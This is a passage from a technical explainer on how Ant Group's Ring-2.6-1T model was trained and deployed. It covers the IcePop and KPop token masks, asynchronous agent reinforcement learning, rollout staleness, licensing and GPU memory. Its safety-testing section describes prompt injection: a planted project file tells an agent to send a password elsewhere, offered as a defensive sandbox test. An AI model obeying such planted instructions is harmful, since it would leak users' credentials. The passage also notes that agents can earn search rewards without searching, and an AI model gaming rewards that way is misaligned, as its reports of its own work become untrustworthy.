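Here $\mu$ is the size of the update step and $\eta$ is a positive constant. The mismatch compounds, so at 1% growth per update it would be about 145 times as large after 500 updates. The theorem holds only "under certain conditions", so it describes how runaway growth can happen but doesn't imply that it happens in every run.

Zhao and colleagues report that the mismatch quickly crashed their mixture-of-experts runs. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) records a collapse in a 30-billion-parameter model. Its benchmark score peaked near 0.34 and fell to about 0.14 by step 449, while the mismatch spiked sharply several times. That run also learned from rollouts generated by older versions of the model, so rounding and routing were not the only causes.

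### IcePop

The textbook correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by $k = p/q$, where $p$ is the probability the training software gives the token and $q$ is the probability the generation software gave it. If the generation software wrote a token half as often as the training software would have, each appearance counts double.

This is right on average for each token, given the text before it, but a few tokens with very large ratios can dominate an update. For one small model after training, Yu and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the random error that was more than twenty times as high with the full correction as with none. An earlier remedy, truncated importance sampling (TIS), caps the ratio at a fixed value such as 2. Zhao and colleagues argue that benchmark scores under TIS may level off as training continues.

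IcePop applies the correction to tokens with moderate ratios and discards the others. The training software adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to increase the quantity $\mathcal{J}$:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{G}\right], \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \mathcal{M}(k_{i,t})\,\min\!\Big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\Big)$$

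The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts and their rollouts. For each prompt, the generation software writes $G$ rollouts, where rollout $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and contributes $S_i$. In its main reinforcement learning stage, Ring-1T trained on 480 prompts per step with eight rollouts each. The formula averages first over the tokens in a rollout and then over the rollouts, so a long rollout counts as much as a short one.

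The advantage $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ measures how well a rollout did compared with the others for the same prompt. It is the rollout's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts succeed and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

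The ratio $r_{i,t}$ compares a token's probability under the new parameters with its probability under the old ones, both calculated by the training software. The clip and the minimum limit how far one batch of rollouts can move this ratio. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once the probability of a token in a successful rollout has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the objective. An update can still reverse a change in the wrong direction.

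All of this comes from GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models. IcePop adds the mask $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\mathcal{M}(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } \alpha \le k \le \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For Ring-1T, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $\beta$ was 5. A token with a ratio of 3 is weighted by 3, while a token with a ratio of 6 is excluded, though the rest of its rollout still counts. The full formula also penalizes moving away from a reference model, but Ant Group set this penalty to zero in the main stage.

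The evidence on benchmark scores comes from Ring-mini-2.0, a model with 16.8 billion parameters. Ant Group trained it on the same data separately with IcePop, TIS and plain GRPO. IcePop stayed ahead of TIS on the 2025 AIME and improved on the starting score of 63% "by over 14%". The final score would be about 72% if the 14% is relative, or about 77% if it is in percentage points.

*Every Step Evolves* compares training with plain GRPO and with IcePop on Ring-1T itself. Under plain GRPO, the mismatch and the size of the updates both rose rapidly, while with IcePop the mismatch stayed much lower and training was stable. This is direct evidence that IcePop stabilizes training at a trillion parameters, but not that it produces a better final model. Zhao and colleagues report that the developers of two other Chinese models, GLM 5 and ERNIE-4.5-VL, also adopted the method.

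IcePop limits the damage from the mismatch, but *Every Step Evolves* acknowledges that the underlying numerical differences between the programs remain and could still destabilize training.

### Where a fixed range fails

On 26 May 2026, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of IcePop's developers, described a flaw in the method. IcePop masked fewer tokens as training went on, even though the gap between the programs kept widening. The team had expected the growing mismatch to push more tokens outside the range. The training software also gave newly written tokens lower and lower probabilities, and training became less stable.

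Both trends can occur together because the mask drops a token only when its ratio crosses a limit. Suppose every token's ratio starts at 1.1 and drifts to 1.8. The average gap between the logarithms of the two probabilities grows sixfold, from 0.10 to 0.59, but IcePop still keeps every token.

The mismatch grew dramatically when the limits were set to 0.4 and 5.0. Guo and colleagues present this as the result of shrinking the range, although 0.4 to 5.0 is slightly wider than the 0.5 to 5 used for Ring-1T. The result therefore shows that training is sensitive to the limits, but not that a wider range is safer.

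A deeper problem is that limits on the ratio allow much larger differences in probability for likely tokens than for unlikely ones. If the training software gives a token a probability of 0.9, the ratio cannot fall below 0.9, because no probability exceeds one. IcePop's lower limit therefore never applies to that token, and the upper limit applies only if the generation software gave it a probability below 0.18. For a token with a probability of 0.001, a change of a few thousandths is enough to cross a limit.

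Yu and colleagues measured this unevenness in 12 million tokens from the small Alibaba model. The typical size of the log ratio, the logarithm of $k$, was 0.115 for tokens with probabilities below 0.5 but only 0.00001 for those above 0.999. IcePop therefore masks mostly unlikely tokens, and Guo and colleagues conclude that it masks too many of them. This may be harmful, because an unlikely token is often where a rollout takes a new direction.

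### KPop's divergence test

KPop replaces the range of ratios with a limit on a divergence. It treats the model's prediction as a choice between two outcomes, this token and everything else, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ in the training software and $q$ and $1-q$ in the generation software. The binary KL divergence between them is:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For a token with $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.002$, the ratio is 10. The first term is 0.02 × ln 10, or 0.046, and the second is −0.018, so the divergence is about 0.03. For a token with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.8, but the terms are 0.529 and −0.161, so the divergence is 0.37. The programs' probabilities differ by less than 2 percentage points for the first token and by 40 for the second. IcePop drops the first token and keeps the second, while a divergence limit of 0.1 would do the reverse.

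Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives a different divergence, so KPop calculates both and uses the larger. yan-sun-x, evidently KPop co-author Yan Sun, gives the rule in *[rollout, algo] feat* (2026), a proposal to add the method to verl, an open-source program for reinforcement learning. The software keeps a token only if

$$\max\{D(p\,\|\,q),\ D(q\,\|\,p)\} \le \varphi$$

and the preset value of $\varphi$ is 2.0. This is much looser than the example suggests. The token with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has divergences of 0.37 and 0.51, so KPop keeps it at the preset value. The table applies the rules to that token and three others.

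| Training probability | Generation probability | Ratio | Larger divergence | IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | KPop, limit 0.1 | KPop, limit 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.03 | drops | keeps | keeps |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.51 | keeps | drops | keeps |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.76 | drops | drops | keeps |
| 0.9999 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 3.01 | keeps | drops | drops |

With a limit of 2.0, KPop keeps even the token in the third row, which has a probability of 90% in one program and 10% in the other. It drops only extreme disagreements, such as the last row, where one program gives the token a probability close to 100% and the other does not. Calculating the divergence in both directions is necessary to catch that token, because $D(p\,\|\,q)$ alone is only 0.51. KPop almost never drops unlikely tokens, since even probabilities of 10% and one in a million give a divergence of just 1.06.

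The preset rule spares unlikely tokens, as Guo and colleagues wanted, but it catches few of the moderate disagreements that IcePop misses. Ant Group may have used a different limit for Ring-2.6-1T. A lower one would make KPop much stricter with high-probability tokens.

The rule also doesn't specify how much an accepted token should count. When Yu and colleagues implemented KPop, they multiplied each accepted token's contribution by $k$, as IcePop does. The first token in the table would then have a weight of 10, twice IcePop's maximum. One configuration in yan-sun-x's proposal applies the mask without this weighting, which avoids such large weights but also loses the correction that weighting provides.

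### Which method trained Ring-2.6-1T?

Ant Group's documents give different methods for keeping training stable. On the model card, inclusionAI credits IcePop, applied to asynchronous training, and promises to publish details of a "Stick-Breaking algorithm". In the abstract of the technical report, dated a month after the release of the weights, Li and colleagues credit KPop and mention neither IcePop nor Stick-Breaking.

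The engineers may have switched from IcePop to KPop during the work, or the card may reuse the description of Ring-1T. Stick-Breaking may also be an earlier name for KPop, though this is a guess from the name. In statistics, stick-breaking means building a set of probabilities by repeatedly splitting one piece off the remainder, and KPop similarly separates one token from everything else.

The technical report is the better authority, because it is later and describes KPop as designed for training this model. It also uses the name more broadly than Guo and colleagues do, for a whole training framework that includes the scheduling of rollouts across coding, search and other agent tasks. In AReaL, reinforcement learning software that Ant Group develops with Tsinghua University, KPop has the narrower meaning. AReaL's developers added it on 17 June 2026 as a way of masking tokens, alongside a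 configuration for IcePop.

### What KPop achieved

With KPop, the average reward during training reportedly rose from 0.54 to 0.68. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems to fix, reportedly rose from 70.8% to 76.28%, or by about 27 problems, although the model card lists 74%. Since 76.28% of 500 isn't a whole number, the score is probably an average over several attempts.

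These figures suggest that the model was still learning useful skills and that training did not collapse. They don't show how much of the gain came from the new mask, because reward normally rises in any successful run, and better tasks or more computation could have produced the same improvement. To isolate the mask's effect, Ant Group would need to start two runs from the same parameters, on the same tasks, one with IcePop and one with KPop, and continue both long enough for IcePop's mismatch to widen. A third run with a different KPop limit would show whether KPop is less sensitive to its setting than IcePop.

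Yu and colleagues compared methods of handling the mismatch at a much smaller scale. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on 7,473 school-level mathematics problems and changed only the method. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, over three training runs per method. The last row is their own method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS).

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
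|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Full ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| TIS, ratio capped at 2 | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| KPop, limit 2.0 | 33.50 | 36.22 | 69.06 |
| CIS | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

IcePop is slightly ahead of KPop on two models and level with it on the third. The gaps on those two models are smaller than the variation between KPop runs, so they are not good evidence that IcePop is better. The three comparisons do count against any general claim that KPop improves results.

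The conditions also favoured IcePop. Each run had only 87 updates, and answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, whereas the flaw that Guo and colleagues found appears as training goes on. KPop may still be the better choice for a long run on agent tasks.

### Remedies from other groups

CIS starts from the odds of a token, $p/(1-p)$, instead of its probability. The two programs' odds differ by a factor of 10.2 for the token with probabilities 0.02 and 0.002, and by a factor of 9 for the token with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. The disagreements are almost equally large on this scale, whereas IcePop treats the first as far worse and KPop treats the second that way.

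Yu and colleagues chose this scale because the typical disagreement in log odds hardly depends on how likely the token is. Across the range of probabilities in their measurements, it varied by a factor of only 1.8. They therefore set one limit on the odds and convert it into a cap on the ratio:

$$\text{weight} = \min\{k,\ 1 + 2.3\,(1-p)\}$$

The first token's weight falls from 10 to 3.25 and the second's from 1.8 to 1.23, so both still contribute to the update. For nearly certain tokens, the software treats $1-p$ as at least 0.005, because otherwise rounding in the stored probabilities would affect the cap.

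CIS has the highest average on all three models, but its lead over IcePop is small and depends on setting its constant to 2.3. When Yu and colleagues tried other positive values on the smallest model, CIS scored between 32.53 and 34.08, below IcePop's 34.18. Like KPop, CIS still needs to be tested on long rollouts in a very large model.

Another approach, routing replay, prevents some of the disagreement. The generation software records which experts it used for each token, and the training software uses the same ones. For Ring-2.6-1T, that would mean storing 608 choices per token, or about 40 MB for a rollout of 65,536 tokens at one byte per choice. Replay removes the differences in routing but leaves the rounding errors within each expert and in attention.

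Yang and colleagues, a team led by Tencent researchers, combined replay with a method called SAT. In each batch, SAT finds the 10% of tokens with the largest gaps and tightens their clipping limit. If the usual limit is a 20% change, a token whose gap is twice the cut-off for this group gets a limit of 4%. SAT restrains only changes that would widen the gap further.

SAT recalculates its cut-off for each batch, so it always acts on the worst tenth, even if all the gaps have grown. IcePop's range is fixed, which is why it could mask fewer tokens as the mismatch widened. In a test with nearly fresh rollouts, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 35.83% on the 2024 AIME with SAT and replay, and 34.17% with SAT alone. The 1.66-point difference is weak evidence, even averaged over eight attempts, because the competition has only 30 problems.

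The divergence KPop uses was already available in earlier work. verl's guide *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026), last updated in February, includes a version based on binary KL divergence. As Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, DPPO uses a divergence to decide whether the model has moved too far from the version that wrote the rollouts, and also checks whether an update would push the token further away. KPop's contribution is to apply the measure to the mismatch between programs. It compares the two programs before the update and drops a token if the divergence is too large in either case.

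All these methods still optimize the probabilities that the training software calculates. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training should instead aim to improve the model as the generation software runs it. This is a reasonable point, because anyone who downloads Ring-2.6-1T will run it on generation software and won't benefit from an update that helps only in the training software.

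## Training the model to carry out long tasks

Ant Group's first trillion-parameter thinking model, Ring-1T, was better at contest problems than at working with existing files. Of the five models compared in *Every Step Evolves*, it had the highest rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, but the lowest score on Aider, a test of editing code. *Every Step Evolves* acknowledges that training had concentrated on reasoning in words and left tool use "under-optimized", and proposes reinforcement learning on agent tasks to fix this. This kind of training became a main part of the work on Ring-2.6-1T.

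### From a bug report to a reward

When the model trains on a mathematics problem, it writes one long text and a program checks the final answer. In agent training, the model writes a little, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. It may repeat this cycle dozens of times before anything can be checked.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a simple set-up for training a model to repair software. Each rollout runs in its own sandbox container, a sealed-off environment with a copy of the project, so a mistake in one rollout can't affect another. The model has one tool for running commands and another for replacing text in a file.

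Suppose a user has filed an issue, reporting that a program crashes when a date field is empty. One rollout might go as follows:

1. The model searches the project for the date field and gets a list of files.
2. It opens one of them and finds a function that assumes a date is always present.
3. It rewrites two lines so that the function accepts an empty date.
4. It runs the project's own tests. One fails because another function relied on the old behaviour, and the model changes that function too.
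5. It submits its patch, the set of changes it has made.
6. A checking program runs a further set of tests. Some failed before the patch and should now pass, while others passed before and should still do so. The reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fails.

The training software then raises or lowers the probability of the tokens the model wrote. The file listings and test results are only context, since the model didn't write them.

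A single reward at the end is a crude signal for such a long task. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlashREINFORCE* that if the patch fails, the update penalizes every token in the rollout, including the correct search in the first step. The same search will also occur in successful rollouts, so the penalty should partly cancel over many attempts.

Difficult tasks may give no training signal, because GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt and there is no difference to learn from when they all fail. If the model has a 5% chance of completing a task, all eight rollouts in a group will fail about two times in three (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). These rollouts are often the longest and use the most compute.

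### Idle hardware

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the software generates a complete batch of rollouts and updates the model before starting the next batch, so each update has to wait for the slowest rollout.

Suppose eight rollouts run side by side and take 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 20 minutes, for a total of 36 minutes of work. All eight slots stay reserved until the longest rollout finishes, which adds up to 160 minutes, so the slots are in use only 22.5% of the time. Seven of the eight are idle for the last 16 minutes.

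This was already a problem when models only wrote text. *APRIL* (2025) reports that generating rollouts takes more than 90% of the running time of reinforcement learning, and that a few long responses stall whole batches. Rollout times vary more in agent tasks, because a rollout may also wait for a program to compile or a test suite to finish. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on training another agent model, says that about one update in five used at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours.

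### C3PO++ and the token budget

Ant Group's first approach, C3PO++, updates the model once enough text is finished, without waiting for every rollout to end. The generation software keeps a pool of rollouts running in parallel. When one finishes, the software moves it to the training pool, adds its length in tokens to a running total and starts a new prompt in its place. When the total reaches a set budget, generation stops and the training software updates the model on the finished rollouts. The unfinished ones stay in the pool and continue with the updated parameters.

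In the example above, suppose each rollout grows by 1,000 tokens a minute and the budget is 16,000 tokens. Not counting any new prompts, the seven shorter rollouts together reach the budget after 4 minutes. The software pauses the longest one with 4,000 tokens written, updates the model and resumes it. If each later round also lasts 4 minutes, the long rollout finishes in the fifth round, so five successive versions of the model each write a fifth of it.

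C3PO++ also discards a rollout that goes through more than a set number of rounds. With a limit of three, it would discard the long rollout after the fourth round, with 16,000 of its 20,000 tokens written. A strict limit therefore removes the longest tasks from training, which are the ones an agent most needs to practise.

In Ring-1T's training, C3PO++ made the rollout phase about 2.5 times as fast and each whole training step about 1.5 times as fast. These figures are consistent with rollouts taking up about 56% of the original step. If rollouts took up 90% of the step, the share given in *APRIL*, the same improvement would make the whole step about 2.2 times as fast. The reward during training and the benchmark results were both similar to those of the ordinary schedule, so the speed-up did not visibly harm the model.

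That comparison used reasoning benchmarks, and agent tasks are harder to pause. A rollout that waits ten minutes for a test suite adds nothing to the token count but still occupies its slot. The software also has to preserve the container, including half-edited files and running programs, until the rollout resumes. But the new attention has a smaller cache, so storing the model's state for a paused rollout takes less memory.

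After each update, the stored memory still comes from the old parameters. An online survey of the field, *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, reports that the developers of two other models, Magistral and Nemotron 3 Super, tried recomputing it each time and found no benefit.

### ASystem

C3PO++ decides when to stop and resume. ASystem, the software underneath it, does the practical work of moving parameters, managing memory and running containers. *Every Step Evolves* describes five main parts:

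- Hybrid Runtime runs generation and training together across thousands of GPUs.
- AMem releases and restores GPU memory as the cluster moves between the two jobs.
- AState copies updated parameters from the training software to the generation software.
- ASandbox supplies the isolated containers for running code and terminal commands.
- AReaL runs the learning algorithm and lets generation, reward calculation and training overlap.

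AState needs to be fast because the generation software can't use an update until it has received it. A trillion parameters take up one or two terabytes at one or two bytes each. *Every Step Evolves* gives the copying time as under 10 seconds in one passage and under one second in another. Either would be short compared with rollouts that last minutes or hours. The survey cites 1.3 seconds for a system from the AI search company Perplexity that copies Kimi K2, a model of about the same size.

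ASandbox matters more for training agents than it did for training Ring-1T. With agent tasks, a training step as large as Ring-1T's would need 3,840 containers, one per rollout, each with its own copy of a project. ASandbox starts a container in about a tenth of a second and handles 5,000 requests a second. It also detects and isolates failed machines so that one broken server doesn't spoil many rollouts.

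### Asynchronous training in Ring-2.6-1T

C3PO++, as described for Ring-1T, still stops generating while the model updates. Asynchronous training removes that pause by having some GPUs generate rollouts continuously while others train on whatever has finished. The generating GPUs pick up new parameters from time to time. In the *Arctic-SWE* experiments, for example, six GPUs generated and two trained.

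The eight slots in the example could then stay busy. A rollout takes 4.5 minutes on average, so over a long run the slots would complete about 35 rollouts every 20 minutes instead of eight. That is 4.4 times the output in the best case, where no time is lost to copying parameters, starting containers or waiting for the trainer.

inclusionAI presents asynchronous training as an innovation of Ring-2.6-1T, but ASystem already supported it in 2025. The newer part seems to be its application to agent work. Li and colleagues describe asynchronous scheduling across coding, search, tool use and workflow execution, all within the KPop framework. Mixing these tasks makes scheduling harder. A search question may take two minutes and a software repair two hours, so a trainer that simply takes the next finished rollout will at first see mostly short tasks.

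inclusionAI states in the model card that the asynchronous design improved training efficiency "by several times", but gives no measurement and doesn't specify the baseline. The claim is plausible, since developers of leading open-weight models gained two to three times in throughput, according to the survey. But throughput is the amount of text the system processes in a given time, and the model may learn less per token from text generated by an older version of itself. A convincing measurement would compare the GPU hours that synchronous and asynchronous training need to reach the same score.

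### The cost of stale rollouts

The model has usually been updated by the time a long rollout finishes. Staleness, or policy lag, is the number of updates between the version that generated a rollout and the version being trained on it. In the Beam model's training, tokens were five versions old on average.

The survey gives a rule of thumb for the lag that builds up if nothing limits it:

$$K \approx \frac{\text{time per rollout}}{\text{time per update}} \times \frac{N_{\text{rollout}}}{N_{\text{train}}}$$

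The second fraction compares the number of GPUs used for generation with the number used for training. If the two are equal, rollouts take 20 minutes and updates happen every 4 minutes, the lag settles at about five updates. Two-hour rollouts would raise it to 30. If the developers set a lower limit on the lag, the trainer periodically runs out of usable rollouts and has to wait, which removes part of the speed-up. In the survey's measurements, a limit of four gave nearly the full speed-up on short texts and steadily less on longer ones. Limits on staleness therefore reduce the speed-up most on long tasks, which are also the tasks that benefit most from asynchronous training.

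Staleness adds to the mismatch that IcePop and KPop were designed to limit, because the two programs now also hold different versions of the model.

Reweighting each token by its probability ratio corrects only part of the problem. Suppose the old version of the model opened the wrong file at the start of a repair, and the new version would almost always open the right one. The ratio reduces the weight of the tokens that opened the wrong file, but it doesn't correct for the next 200 steps, which the new version would rarely reach. The new version may give each token in those steps about the same probability as the old one did, so their ratios would be close to 1.

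Hu and colleagues state a limit on the resulting error:

$$|J(\pi)-\mathcal{L}_{\mu}(\pi)| \le 2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\Big)^2$$

On the left, $J(\pi)$ is the average reward the new version $\pi$ would earn, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mu}(\pi)$ is the token-corrected estimate from rollouts by the old version $\mu$. On the right, $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest difference between the two versions' predictions at position $t$. If that difference is the same at every position, the limit grows with the square of the rollout's length, so it is a hundred times as high for a rollout ten times as long.

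The formula gives the worst case. If the difference is 0.001 at each of 10,000 positions, the sum is 10 and its square is 100, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formula shows why staleness is more dangerous in longer sequences, but developers have to find out by experiment how much lag a particular run can tolerate.

The experimental results appear to conflict. The survey reports experiments on two small models trained at a lag of 12 with several standard corrections, including IcePop's mask. Some runs collapsed, and others survived longer depending on the thresholds. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at a lag of about eight for 1,450 updates without a collapse. They replayed the expert choices and rejected any rollout whose predictions had changed too much on average.

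The difference in lag may account for some of this, but the method also seems to matter. When Hu and colleagues masked individual tokens instead of rejecting whole rollouts, training of a small model collapsed near update 1,200. Masking a token still leaves it in the history of every later token. The collapse is a reason for caution about IcePop and KPop, which both mask individual tokens, though it doesn't directly test either method at a trillion parameters. The model card doesn't give the lag at which Ant Group trained Ring-2.6-1T.

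Hu and colleagues also found a failure specific to agents. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO stopped calling its Python tool within about 200 updates. With their method, the model still made 3.25 calls per rollout at update 600 and averaged 37.0 on three mathematics tests, compared with 30.3 for ordinary GRPO. Such a failure may not show up in overall reward at first, because a model can solve some problems without the tool.

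### How other systems limit staleness

Developers can limit how old a rollout is, how much of it is old, or how much the model has changed since it was generated. The simplest rule, in *Arctic-SWE*, drops any rollout more than a set number of model versions old. The survey describes a similar cut-off for GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule better suited to long tasks. It keeps a rollout if a large enough share of its tokens are fresh, meaning no more than a few model versions old. Suppose an agent wrote 10,000 tokens, waited an hour for a test suite and then wrote another 90,000. A limit on the age of the oldest token might discard the whole rollout, while a rule that requires 80% fresh tokens would keep it. The training software also picks the stalest usable rollouts first, before they expire.

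*LoongSage* (2026), a paper on a framework for training agents, describes limits on how far generation may run ahead of training. If each update uses 64 prompts and the developers allow three updates of staleness, the window is 64 × (1 + 3) = 256 prompts. A long request may still span any number of updates, so limiting the window doesn't always limit the age of a single rollout.

*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a method close to C3PO++, in which long rollouts pause for a parameter update and then resume with the new parameters. An optional filter removes a whole group when one of its rollouts is too old. This keeps the comparison within each group fair but may discard seven good rollouts because of one old one. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by generating one rollout per prompt and comparing its reward with the average for the whole batch.

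| Method | What it limits | What happens beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| C3PO++, in *Every Step Evolves* | rounds spent unfinished | discards the rollout |
| *Arctic-SWE* | age in versions | discards the rollout |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | share of old tokens | rejects the rollout |
| *LoongSage* | how far generation runs ahead | holds back prompts or finished rollouts |
| *TeleChat to Xing4* | age in versions | can discard the whole group |
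| FlashREINFORCE, from Hu and colleagues | average change in the model's predictions | rejects the rollout |

The last rule is the most direct because it measures how much the model has changed, which age only approximates. Ten tiny updates may alter a model less than one large one. But the software has to process a rollout with the current model before it can apply the rule, so it can't detect wasted work early. An age limit takes less computation to check, and developers can use both.

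### The training environments

An efficient training system still needs tasks with reliable rewards. Ant Group trained Ring-2.6-1T in environments for repairing code in complete projects, searching the web and apps, and using general software tools. It reportedly gathered about 300,000 pairs of issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) for the coding tasks and 197 tool servers for the others. Each tool server provides functions the model can call, such as looking up an order or creating a calendar entry.

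A pair of this kind is useful because it contains both a problem and a human solution. Developers can restore the project to its state before the fix, give the model the issue, and hold back the pull request's tests to mark its answer. They also have to rebuild a working container with the right versions of the software the project needs. In a sound task, the tests fail on the old code and pass on the human fix. Many old projects no longer install cleanly, so the number of usable tasks may be well below 300,000. Developers should also remove any issue that appears in a benchmark, or the model may later be tested on a problem it has practised.

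Search tasks are easier to build but harder to grade fairly. A program can check a short answer, but the model may already know that answer from earlier training and earn the reward without searching. In tool-use tasks, a program can check the final state, such as whether the right order now has the right address, but it will miss any damage that nobody thought to check for.

Some rollouts fail because of the environment. If a container crashes after the model has written a correct patch, the reward is 0 and the update discourages the right actions. Solar Open 2's developers log a reason for every failed rollout, exclude those caused by a collapsed environment and then restore the group's size. Ant Group's ASandbox addresses the same problem at an earlier stage by isolating machines that fail.

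The number of environments also affects how widely a skill carries over. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes training across more than 10,000 environments in over 20 domains. These environments are not directly comparable with Ant Group's tool servers, since one server may support many tasks. Meituan also added the kinds of noise that occur in real use. A model trained only on tools that always work gets little practice at recovering from tool failures.

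### Limits on long workflows

Ant Group listed weak tool use among Ring-1T's deficiencies, along with confusion about its own identity and unprompted switches between languages. The model's rollouts stopped at 65,536 tokens, and at 32,768 in the later stage of general training. An agent working through a large codebase can need more tokens than either limit allows.

inclusionAI says Ring-2.6-1T is "more stable" in tasks with many steps. That claim is only relative, and the model could still fail often because small risks add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. Training on complete tasks can improve both the individual steps and the ability to notice and undo an error, but a reward of 0 or 1 at the end isn't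 enough to tell which of the two has improved.

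## Getting the weights and running the model

Anyone can download Ring-2.6-1T for free and test it on their own long tasks, but running it takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. By November 2026, few if any companies still seemed to offer it as a hosted service.

### What the release includes

inclusionAI published the finished model's weights, the code needed to load them and a technical report. Li and colleagues write that they released every checkpoint, or saved set of parameters, in the 2.6 family. inclusionAI also published the base model, so developers can apply their own later training instead of starting from a model that already reasons in inclusionAI's way.

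The main omission is the training text. For the previous generation, the European Open Source AI Index also found no training code, no hardware information and no datasheet describing the training data. It found no preprint either, but the June report fills that gap for version 2.6. The Hugging Face page for the report by Li and colleagues linked to two models but no datasets. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the training or search the training text for benchmark questions.

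The MIT licence permits almost any use. A company may modify the model, build it into a closed commercial product and sell the result without paying Ant Group or publishing its changes. Anyone who passes on a copy has to include the copyright notice and the licence text. Unlike some open-weight licences, the MIT licence doesn't ban particular uses or require very large companies to ask permission. It also offers no warranty, so users have no claim against Ant Group under it if the model causes damage.

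### Safety testing

inclusionAI's model card describes no safety testing. It covers agent work, reasoning effort, training and deployment, but not how often the model helps with dangerous requests or whether instructions hidden in a web page can take over an agent. The technical report's abstract doesn't mention safety either.

No outside safety test of Ring-2.6-1T has turned up, though one may exist. The nearest thing is the *Ling-3.0-flash Evaluation Explorer*, which presents one person's tests of a newer and much smaller Ling model. It has 845 records from 12 phases of testing, including some on security. The public version leaves out the prompts and the model's responses, so readers can't judge how demanding the security tests were. Even good results would be weak evidence that Ring-2.6-1T is safe, because it has about eight times as many parameters and was trained differently.

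The gap matters more for a model that runs commands than for one that only chats. A hosting company can filter requests and answers, but people who run the weights themselves have no filter unless they add one. Further training can also weaken any refusals the model has learned, and Ant Group can't recall the copies. A company that wants to use the model as an agent should first test it in a sandbox, without access to real accounts. One test is to plant a file in a software project with an instruction to send a password elsewhere, then ask the agent to fix an unrelated bug and see whether it follows the instruction.

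### How much memory it needs

The reseller Haimaker lists inclusionAI's Ring-2.6-1T at 1,025,657,871,744 parameters. The weights take up 1.03 TB in FP8, which uses one byte per parameter, or 2.05 TB in bfloat16, which uses two. The KV cache needs additional memory. FP8 rounds numbers more coarsely than bfloat16, but it halves the memory the weights need and the amount of weight data the GPUs have to read. Downloading the FP8 weights takes about two and a quarter hours at 1 gigabit per second.

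Haimaker's count is about 13 billion higher than the 1,012.5 billion listed for Ring-2.5-1T. An extra layer for multi-token prediction, with its own 257 experts, would add almost exactly that many parameters. Such a layer drafts upcoming tokens for the main model to check, which can speed up text generation. In its instructions for Ling-2.6-1T, inclusionAI labels the standard set-up as running without multi-token prediction.

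SGLang's guide to the model provides a check on the calculation. On a machine with four NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, the loaded model takes up about 238.5 GB on each, or 954 GB in all. GPU software usually counts in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than ordinary ones, so the total is about 1.02 TB in ordinary units, close to the size of a trillion one-byte parameters.

The software has to divide the model among whichever GPUs the user chooses. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer across several GPUs, which work on the same token at once and combine their results. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a different set of layers, and each group passes its output to the next.

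| Set-up | GPUs | How the model is divided | Weights per GPU, in binary GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, bfloat16 | 32, in four machines | tensor 8, pipeline 4 | 60 |
| Model card, FP8 | 32, in four machines | tensor 8, pipeline 4 | 30 |
| vLLM's guide, FP8 | 8 NVIDIA B300 or AMD MI300X | tensor 8 | 119 |
| SGLang's guide, FP8 | 8 NVIDIA H200 or B200 | tensor 8 | 119 |
| SGLang's guide, FP8 | 4 NVIDIA GB300 | tensor 4 | 239 |

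The model card's example uses 32 GPUs, four times as many as vLLM's *inclusionAI/Ring-2.6-1T* guide, but 32 is not a minimum. With that many, even the bfloat16 version fits on older 80 GB GPUs, and the FP8 version leaves plenty of memory for conversations. The example may also date from the previous generation, because the card's instructions install a version of SGLang labelled "ling_2_5". SGLang's guide to Ling-2.5-1T allows at most eight-way tensor parallelism, uses pipeline parallelism to add machines, and suggests four machines for better throughput.

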